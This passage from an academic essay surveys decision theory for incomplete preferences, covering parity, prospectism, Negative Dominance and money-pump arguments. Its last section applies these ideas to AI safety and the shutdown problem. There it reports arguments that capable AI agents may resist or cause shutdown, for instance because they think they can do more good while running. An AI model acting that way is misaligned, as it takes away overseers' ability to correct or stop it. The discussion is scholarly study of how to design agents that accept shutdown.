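2. The Sure-Thing Principle: if two gambles have the same outcome in some states, you can ignore those states when comparing them.
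3. Commensurable Coin-Flip Indifference: if X is at least as good as Y in every respect you care about, you are coin-flip indifferent between X and Y.

Now consider four gambles over three equally likely states, with poison as an outcome that is worse than tea and coffee in every respect.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Tea | Coffee | Poison |
| K2 | Poison | Coffee | Tea |
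| K3 | Coffee | Poison | Tea |
| K4 | Coffee | Tea | Poison |

K1 and K2 both give you coffee in state 2 and differ only in swapping tea and poison between the other states, so by premises 2 and 3 you should be indifferent between them. You should also be indifferent between K2 and K3, which swap only coffee and poison, and between K3 and K4, which swap only tea and poison. By Transitivity, you should be indifferent between K1 and K4. Both give you poison in state 3, so by the Sure-Thing Principle you can ignore that state, and you are coin-flip indifferent between tea and coffee. If we sweeten both drinks in one of the two coin flips, you must prefer that one, which contradicts LINK.

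A defender of LINK must deny one of these premises, and Transitivity seems the best one to deny. Comparing options state by state naturally motivates the Sure-Thing Principle, and we could hardly reason about chances without the third premise. But if your attitude to two gambles depends on which of their outcomes occur in the same state, there is less reason to expect indifference between gambles to be transitive. The drawback is that indifference between gambles would then work differently from equality between outcomes, which is transitive by Schoenfield's definition.

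### Paying or rolling

Doody agrees that the usual arguments for Never Worse are inconclusive, but he has another objection to prospectism. Suppose you can either pay $2.50 for the larger box, leaving you with $17.50 of the bonus, or roll a die for free. If you roll a 1, you get the regular box. If you roll anything else, you get the larger box with the full $20.

| | Heads, 1 | Heads, 2–6 | Tails, 1 | Tails, 2–6 |
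|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Skiing and $17.50 | Skiing and $17.50 | Beach and $17.50 | Beach and $17.50 |
| Roll | Beach | Skiing and $20 | Skiing | Beach and $20 |

Either way, you have an even chance of each holiday. Rolling gets you $16.67 on average, so if you value money linearly and are neutral about risk, prospectism requires you to pay. But rolling can't leave you with a worse outcome than paying, and five times out of six it leaves you with a better one. Doody says that rolling "predominates" over paying, and thinks it must at least be permissible.

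Hare's defence of taking the bonus doesn't help here. In that case he could say that you had no reason to take the regular box, but here you do have a reason to roll, since you will probably be better off. Doody argues in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* that prospectism gives reasons like this no weight. Rolling offers the same chances of the same outcomes as taking the regular box plus a five-sixths chance of $20, so prospectism must treat the two options alike, although the second can never turn out better than paying.

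Prospectists have a reasonable answer to Doody's case. If the die lands on 1, you face the original puzzle, with a bonus of $17.50 for having paid. If it lands on anything else, paying costs you $2.50. A one-sixth chance of $17.50 is worth about $2.92, and a five-sixths chance of losing $2.50 costs about $2.08. So anyone who already thinks the bonus counts in the original puzzle has a reason to pay, and the case mainly challenges people who were undecided about that puzzle.

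Doody shows that a compromise that requires the bonus in the original puzzle but permits rolling is unstable. Suppose the larger box has the $20, and you can add either a dollar or a lottery ticket to the regular box. The ticket has a tiny chance of winning a million dollars, but you would rather have the dollar. On the compromise view, you must prefer the larger box to the regular box with the dollar. But you needn't prefer it to the regular box with the ticket, which is never worse than the larger box and might be much better. So replacing the dollar with something you like less makes the regular box a permissible choice.

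He then derives a second impossibility result, using neither Neutrality nor Never Worse. Under one of its principles, if an option is never worse than an alternative and is probably better, you needn't prefer the alternative. Another, Orthogonal Equipoise, applies when you can compare the options' outcomes in every state. You must then be indifferent between the options if their possible advantages over each other, weighted by probability, balance out.

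Doody first uses Orthogonal Equipoise to recover the verdict about the boxes. Imagine one button that moves the skiing holiday from tails to heads, and another that moves the beach holiday from heads to tails. You should be indifferent about pressing each, and therefore about pressing both, which turns the regular box into the larger box without its bonus. By similar reasoning, you must prefer:

1. Paying to the regular box with a sure $17.
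2. The regular box with a sure $17 to the regular box with a five-sixths chance of $20.25, which is worth $16.875.
3. The regular box with that chance to rolling.

So you must prefer paying to rolling, which contradicts the first principle. Doody thinks that people who sympathise with Never Worse should reject transitivity. Rejecting it would also deal with the coin-flip argument and Mira's two bets, so LINK's defenders have some reason to do so, though they would then have to worry about money pumps.

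### Negative Dominance

Under Negative Dominance, you can prefer one gamble to another only if at least one outcome of the first is better than at least one outcome of the second. Those two outcomes can occur in different states, so the principle allows a position between LINK and UNANIMITY. You prefer skiing with $20 to skiing without it, so Negative Dominance is compatible with requiring you to take the larger box. Lederman (2023) points out in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* that you don't take home a gamble, only one of its outcomes. Much of LINK's appeal comes from this fact.

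But Negative Dominance conflicts with Independence, a standard axiom of expected utility theory. Independence says that mixing two gambles with the same chance of a third doesn't change which you prefer. Suppose Mira can toss a coin and either win four matchsticks and lose two marbles, or win four marbles and lose two matchsticks. She doesn't prefer either result to what she has now, so by Negative Dominance she shouldn't prefer the toss. Lederman argues in four steps that Independence requires her to prefer it:

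1. Mira is indifferent between what she has and an even chance of winning or losing four matchsticks. The same goes for marbles.
2. By Independence, she is also indifferent between what she has and a four-sided die that decides which of these four gains and losses she gets.
3. Now improve the die. If she loses four matchsticks she also gets four marbles, and if she loses four marbles she also gets four matchsticks. She must prefer this to what she has.
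4. Two results of the improved die give her four marbles and cost her either four matchsticks or none. Together they are worth the same to her as four marbles minus two matchsticks. The other two are worth the same as four matchsticks minus two marbles. By Independence, the improved die is as good as the coin toss, so she must prefer the toss.

Some rules rank one gamble above another exactly when every utility function in a set gives the first higher expected utility. All such rules satisfy Independence, so they must violate Negative Dominance in cases like this. LINK's second clause, by contrast, permits Mira to refuse the toss. Lederman proves that one can consistently combine Negative Dominance with stochastic dominance if one gives up Independence. On that view, you must take the $20 in Doody's puzzle, but Mira needn't take the toss. Lederman is unsure whether to accept this view, because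 he doesn't know why Independence would fail for someone who is neutral about risk.

Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance because of their job example, where it makes sense to prefer the sure package to the gamble without preferring it to either package the gamble might yield. Lederman worries that averages hide how pay and holiday are combined in each outcome. A coin toss between $200,000 with 55 days of holiday and $100,000 with 5 days has the same averages as their gamble, but its two results are easy to rank. In their gamble, you get high pay only by giving up most of your holiday. The comparison shows that averages leave something out, but it doesn't explain why preferring the sure package would be a mistake.

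Tarsney and colleagues use Negative Dominance to argue against incomparability. Suppose that neither an artist's life nor a banker's is better than the other, even if the artist gets a small raise, and that there are two lotteries that determine which of these lives Ann and Ben lead.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First lottery, Ann | Artist | Banker |
| First lottery, Ben | Banker | Artist |
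| Second lottery, Ann | Artist with a raise | Banker |
| Second lottery, Ben | Artist with a raise | Banker |

The first lottery always produces one artist and one banker, and the second produces two artists or two bankers. If the two lives are incomparable, it seems that neither of these pairs is better than the mixed pair. By Negative Dominance, the second lottery is then not better than the first. But it gives each person a better prospect, with the same chances as in the first lottery plus a raise if they become an artist. According to a principle that Tarsney and colleagues call Personal Good, that makes it better overall. They conclude that believers in incomparability must give up one of the two principles.

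This adds little extra difficulty for someone who accepts LINK. They already reject the reasoning that makes the second lottery better for Ben, because neither lottery gives him a better life than the other would, whichever way the coin lands. The argument is a bigger problem for people who accept stochastic dominance for each person and Negative Dominance for the group. They can still reply, because Tarsney and colleagues show that the two principles also conflict without any incomparability, in cases with infinitely many possible outcomes and no limit on population size. At least one of the principles therefore has exceptions, whether or not outcomes can be on a par.

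## Money pumps and whether incomplete preferences can be rational

All the rules so far deal with one choice at a time. Schoenfield's paper contains no argument about series of choices, and Bales and colleagues set the problem aside as too large for their paper. The best-known attack on incomplete preferences uses a money pump, a series of choices that leaves the agent with something worse than it could have kept, even though its preferences permit each choice. If the attack succeeds, parity might still exist, but a rational person would have to form preferences between outcomes that are on a par.

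### Losing a dollar by permitted steps

Suppose you have a skiing voucher and a dollar, and someone offers you a beach voucher in exchange for both. You have no preference, so you may accept. They then offer you the skiing voucher alone in exchange for the beach voucher. Again you have no preference, so you may accept. You now have your original voucher but one dollar less, and this can happen even if you knew about both offers in advance.

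Bales and colleagues describe a version that repeats. You swap skiing for the beach, pay ten cents to upgrade to a slightly better beach voucher, and swap that back for skiing. A hundred rounds cost you ten dollars. The upgrade is worth more to you than ten cents, so you have to take it, but you could refuse either of the other swaps.

This makes the pump weaker than the one against cyclic preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines that a dean has offered you a full professorship at $5,000. You prefer it to an associate professorship at $5,500, which you prefer to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because each step up brings more prestige for slightly less money. But you prefer the assistant professorship to the full one because it pays much more. The dean charges $20 for each swap. Your preferences require you to pay each time, and after three swaps you have your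 first contract back and have lost $60.

You could protect yourself from this dean by foreseeing where the swaps lead and stopping early. But he can also ask for the money first. You can pay him now to keep the full professorship. If you refuse, he offers the associate post, and if you refuse that too, you choose between the assistant post and the full one. You would choose the assistant post at the last step, so you would take the associate post at the step before. Your first choice is therefore between paying for the full professorship and getting the associate post, and you prefer to pay.

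With the vouchers, by contrast, you may refuse at any point, and the person making the offers might end up giving you a trip to the beach. Gustafsson calls a pump like this "non-forcing" and agrees that it would be a poor way to exploit anyone. A theory of rational choice still has a problem if it permits you to lose a dollar knowingly, but people with incomplete preferences might still have a rational way to avoid the loss.

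LINK permits each swap on its own, because each is a choice between known outcomes that are on a par. If we apply LINK to whole plans, it forbids accepting both swaps, because you know that refusing both would leave you a dollar better off.

We could also apply LINK to the first swap, given what you expect to do next. If you are certain that you will accept the second offer, you must refuse the first. If you are certain that you will refuse the second, you may accept the first. But if you aren't sure, LINK gives no verdict, because accepting can't turn out better than refusing but might turn out worse.

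Prospectism permits the loss too. In the drinks example, you may swap sweetened tea for coffee, which scores higher on v2, and then coffee for plain tea, which scores higher on v1. Peterson (2015), in *Prospectism and the weak money pump argument*, argues that we should reject any theory that permits choices you know in advance will bring a sure loss. But this argument doesn't help decide between LINK and UNANIMITY, because neither forbids either swap taken by itself.

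Prospectists could require you to use the same completion throughout, but then you would act just like someone with complete preferences. In *Ensemble prospectism* (2017), Kaivanto instead uses all coherent completions together and shows that the resulting rule is immune to Peterson's pump. He also compares it to a puzzle in which someone writes down two different numbers, shows you one at random and asks whether it is the larger. You can draw a random number yourself and answer yes if the number you see is higher than yours. If your number falls between the other two, you are certain to be right, and otherwise you have an even chance, so overall you do better than chance. Kaivanto argues that his rule similarly gives you better than even odds of choosing the option that turns out to have more utility. That is useful if you will later discover which option you prefer, but if the options are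 on a par, neither is better, so you have no such preference to discover.

### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

Gustafsson argues that a more elaborate pump forces people with incomplete preferences to pay. Suppose you have a skiing voucher and $2. You have no preference between skiing and the beach, and a dollar or two either way doesn't change that. You know you will get up to four offers, in this order, and that the series ends when you accept one.

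| Offer | What you end up with if you accept |
|---|---|
| 1 | Skiing and $1 |
| 2 | Skiing |
| 3 | Beach and $1 |
| 4 | Beach |

If you refuse all four, you keep skiing and $2. To work out what you should do, start from the end:

- At offer 4, you have no preference between the beach and skiing with $2, so you may accept or refuse.
- At offer 3, refusing might leave you with the beach and no money, which is worse than the beach and $1. It can't get you anything you prefer to the beach and $1, so you must accept.
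- At offer 2, you are therefore choosing between skiing and the beach with $1, and you may do either.
- At offer 1, refusing might leave you with skiing and no money, which is worse than skiing and $1, and it can't get you anything you prefer. So you must accept, and you pay a dollar although you could have kept everything.

The verdicts at offers 1 and 3 depend on a rule of caution: don't give something up for a later choice between a worse version of it and something you don't prefer to it. The same rule protects you from the two-step pump, since it tells you to refuse the first swap. Gustafsson derives it from four premises:

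1. If you know what choices you will face, it is irrational to give something up and then choose a worse version of it.
2. If a series of choices is irrational, but your beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
3. Whether a choice is rational depends only on the options you can still reach, and not on those you have already passed up.
4. Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what you will in fact choose later.

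Suppose you refuse the beach with $1 at offer 3 and then accept the beach without the $1 at offer 4. By premise 1, this pair of choices is irrational, so by premise 2 one of the choices must be irrational. It can't be the second, because by premise 3 only your remaining options matter, and you don't prefer either one to the other. So refusing offer 3 was irrational. By premise 4, it would have been irrational even if you had gone on to refuse offer 4.

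The rest of the argument needs a few more assumptions. One is that if two options remain unranked when the first is made slightly worse, they also remain unranked when the second is made slightly worse instead. Another is that you can reason backwards, at least as long as you haven't already chosen irrationally. Gustafsson also assumes that you mustn't pay for what you could keep for free, and that preferences that would force you to do so in some possible situation are irrational even if you never face it. He adds that an exploiter could extend the series backwards until you paid a large sum at the start to make the exploiter go away.

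Gustafsson also answers the objection that a finite mind can't rank infinitely many outcomes. He takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options if you compare them, so completeness doesn't require you to have compared them already. A calculator can likewise work out the sum of any two numbers without storing every sum in advance. His answer seems right, but it doesn't help with the skiing and beach vouchers, which you have compared without ranking.

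Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity assume completeness, so they depend on this argument too. People who keep Never Worse by denying transitivity, as Doody recommends, have preferences that Gustafsson classes as incomplete. He has no separate pump against such preferences, so the argument above is the main threat to their position.

### Remembering what you turned down

Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), rejects the idea that the past is irrelevant. He suggests never choosing an option that you like less than one you have already turned down. Under this policy, you can refuse Gustafsson's first two offers and then take the beach with $1 at offer 3. If you refuse that too, you won't accept the beach without the dollar at offer 4, so you will keep skiing and $2. Either way, you haven't paid for anything you could have kept.

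Thornley shows that the policy never makes you act against a preference, provided that your preferences are transitive and you know what choices are coming. Suppose you turned down X and now have to choose between Y and Z. The policy rules out Y because you prefer X to Y. Choosing Z would go against a preference only if you preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, you would also prefer X to Z. Both remaining options would be worse than X, and you would have foreseen this and kept X.

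The policy is a form of resolute choice, which means sticking to a plan even if you wouldn't choose that way without it. Resolute choice is a poor defence of cyclic preferences, since at some point you must act against your preference. Gustafsson considers several ways around this. For example, you might change your preferences when you make the plan, but that suggests there was something wrong with the old ones. You might bind yourself so that you can't deviate, but then you have an option that the original case didn't include. You don't need these workarounds if you merely lack a preference, and Gustafsson admits that a requirement to stick to your plan whenever you don't prefer to abandon it would block his argument for completeness.

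He objects that nothing could justify such a requirement, because by offer 4 the beach with $1 is no longer available. It is a sunk cost and shouldn't affect what you do. He is right that the lost offer gives you no reason to prefer skiing. But you don't need one, since you may choose either option, and you can decide between them by looking back at what you refused.

If you also know that you will decide this way, refusing the earlier offers carries no risk. The rule of caution forbids you to refuse them anyway, because under that rule every choice you *could* rationally make later counts, even one you are certain you won't make. Gustafsson accepts this consequence, but it makes premise 2 doubtful. Suppose you have excellent evidence that you will refuse offer 4, and then you surprise yourself by accepting it. Each choice may have been rational when you made it, although together they left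 you with less than you could have had. Gustafsson replies that a ban on the series would be useless if it never ruled out any particular choice. That may be true, but it doesn't show that one of the choices was irrational.

Peterson mentions a simpler rule, proposed by Nicolas Espinoza, that you should swap only if the new option is better than, or exactly as good as, the one you have. This also stops the pumps, but you will never exchange a skiing voucher for a beach voucher, or the reverse, so your holiday depends on which voucher you happened to get first.

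Elga uses a similar series of choices to argue against imprecise credences. He offers you two bets, one right after the other, with no new evidence in between.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Second bet | Win $15 | Lose $10 |

If you take both bets, you are certain to gain $5. If your credence in rain is p, the first bet has an expected value of 15 − 25p dollars and the second has 25p − 10. The first is worth taking if p is below 0.6, and the second if p is above 0.4, so anyone with a precise credence should take at least one. But suppose your credences range from 0.1 to 0.8. Each bet has a positive expected value on some of your credence functions and a negative one on others, so CREDAL-UNANIMITY permits you to refuse each of them and miss a sure $5. If we apply it to plans instead of single bets, it requires you to take both rather than refuse both,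 because taking both is worth $5 more on every function.

You could adopt a policy of taking the second bet if you refused the first. Elga objects with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. The second bet offers her the same money at the same odds whether or not she refused an earlier one, so he thinks it can't be optional in one case and compulsory in the other. This is essentially Gustafsson's premise 3, and the same reply is available. Sally can follow the policy even if it isn't compulsory. She could also be cautious and take the first bet, since she then can't end up refusing both.

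### Do capable AI agents need complete preferences?

Thornley's post is part of a debate about AI safety. Many writers in the field have claimed that certain theorems imply that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk following a strategy worse than another it could have followed. They conclude that sufficiently advanced AI agents will maximise expected utility and therefore probably seek power and resist shutdown.

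*There are no coherence theorems* argues that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, one of which is completeness, but their theorem isn't about bad strategies. The complete class theorem is, but it assumes completeness. Money-pump arguments are meant to fill the gap, but they need premises that one can reject. Thornley also points out that predicting what AI agents will do is different from showing what rationality requires. If an agent does avoid options worse than those it has turned down, the money pumps for completeness won't work on it, whether or not rationality requires it to avoid them.

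John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that incomplete preferences are a disadvantage even if nobody can exploit them. They imagine two people, John and David, who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one.

| | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John would veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto one from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose each agrees to give up his veto with some probability. If they choose the probabilities well, they will end up with anchovy as often as before, but with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, so both gain. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them.

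They present this as a sketch and list several problems with it. For example, the two people may disagree about which offers are likely, and they consider the future when they make the agreement but ignore it when they trade. A more basic problem is that the pair follow something like Espinoza's rule, which forbids swaps between unranked options. An agent that allows such swaps could go from mushroom to anchovy and then to pepperoni without changing its preferences. So the example shows that refusing these swaps can leave an agent worse off, but it doesn't show that every agent with incomplete preferences has to end up worse off in this way.

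Neither post refers to Schoenfield's paper in its argument. Wentworth and Lorell were responding to Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences to solve the shutdown problem, which is to design useful AI agents that don't interfere with their own off switch. As Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon explain in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Thornley proved that an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed. He also argued that agents capable enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that many agents would favour preventing shutdown under Thornley's assumptions, because they plausibly think they can do more good while running.

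Incomplete preferences might help because they are insensitive to mild sweetening. If an agent has no preference between stopping now and stopping later, and a small gain or loss doesn't change this, it has little reason to give something up to influence the button. But if Wentworth and Lorell are right, such an agent might form the missing preference and so come to care about the button.

Benavoli and colleagues solve the shutdown problem differently, by giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority over every other task. They want AI systems to handle incomplete preferences because the people those systems serve have them. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer, without letting them say they can't rank the two. Someone who has to choose anyway may choose differently on different days. A system that assumes complete preferences will then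 treat her as less than fully rational, which may give it less reason to defer to her.

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that AI agents designed as optimisers can't recognise such cases. Some combine all their objectives into a single score, which assumes completeness. Others list every option that no alternative beats on all objectives, but this doesn't show whether two options on the list are equal, unranked or far apart in value. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake could both be on the list if having cake is one of the objectives. If Wang is right, agents that use a single score have complete preferences because of how their designers built them, whether or not money pumps give them a reason to have complete preferences.
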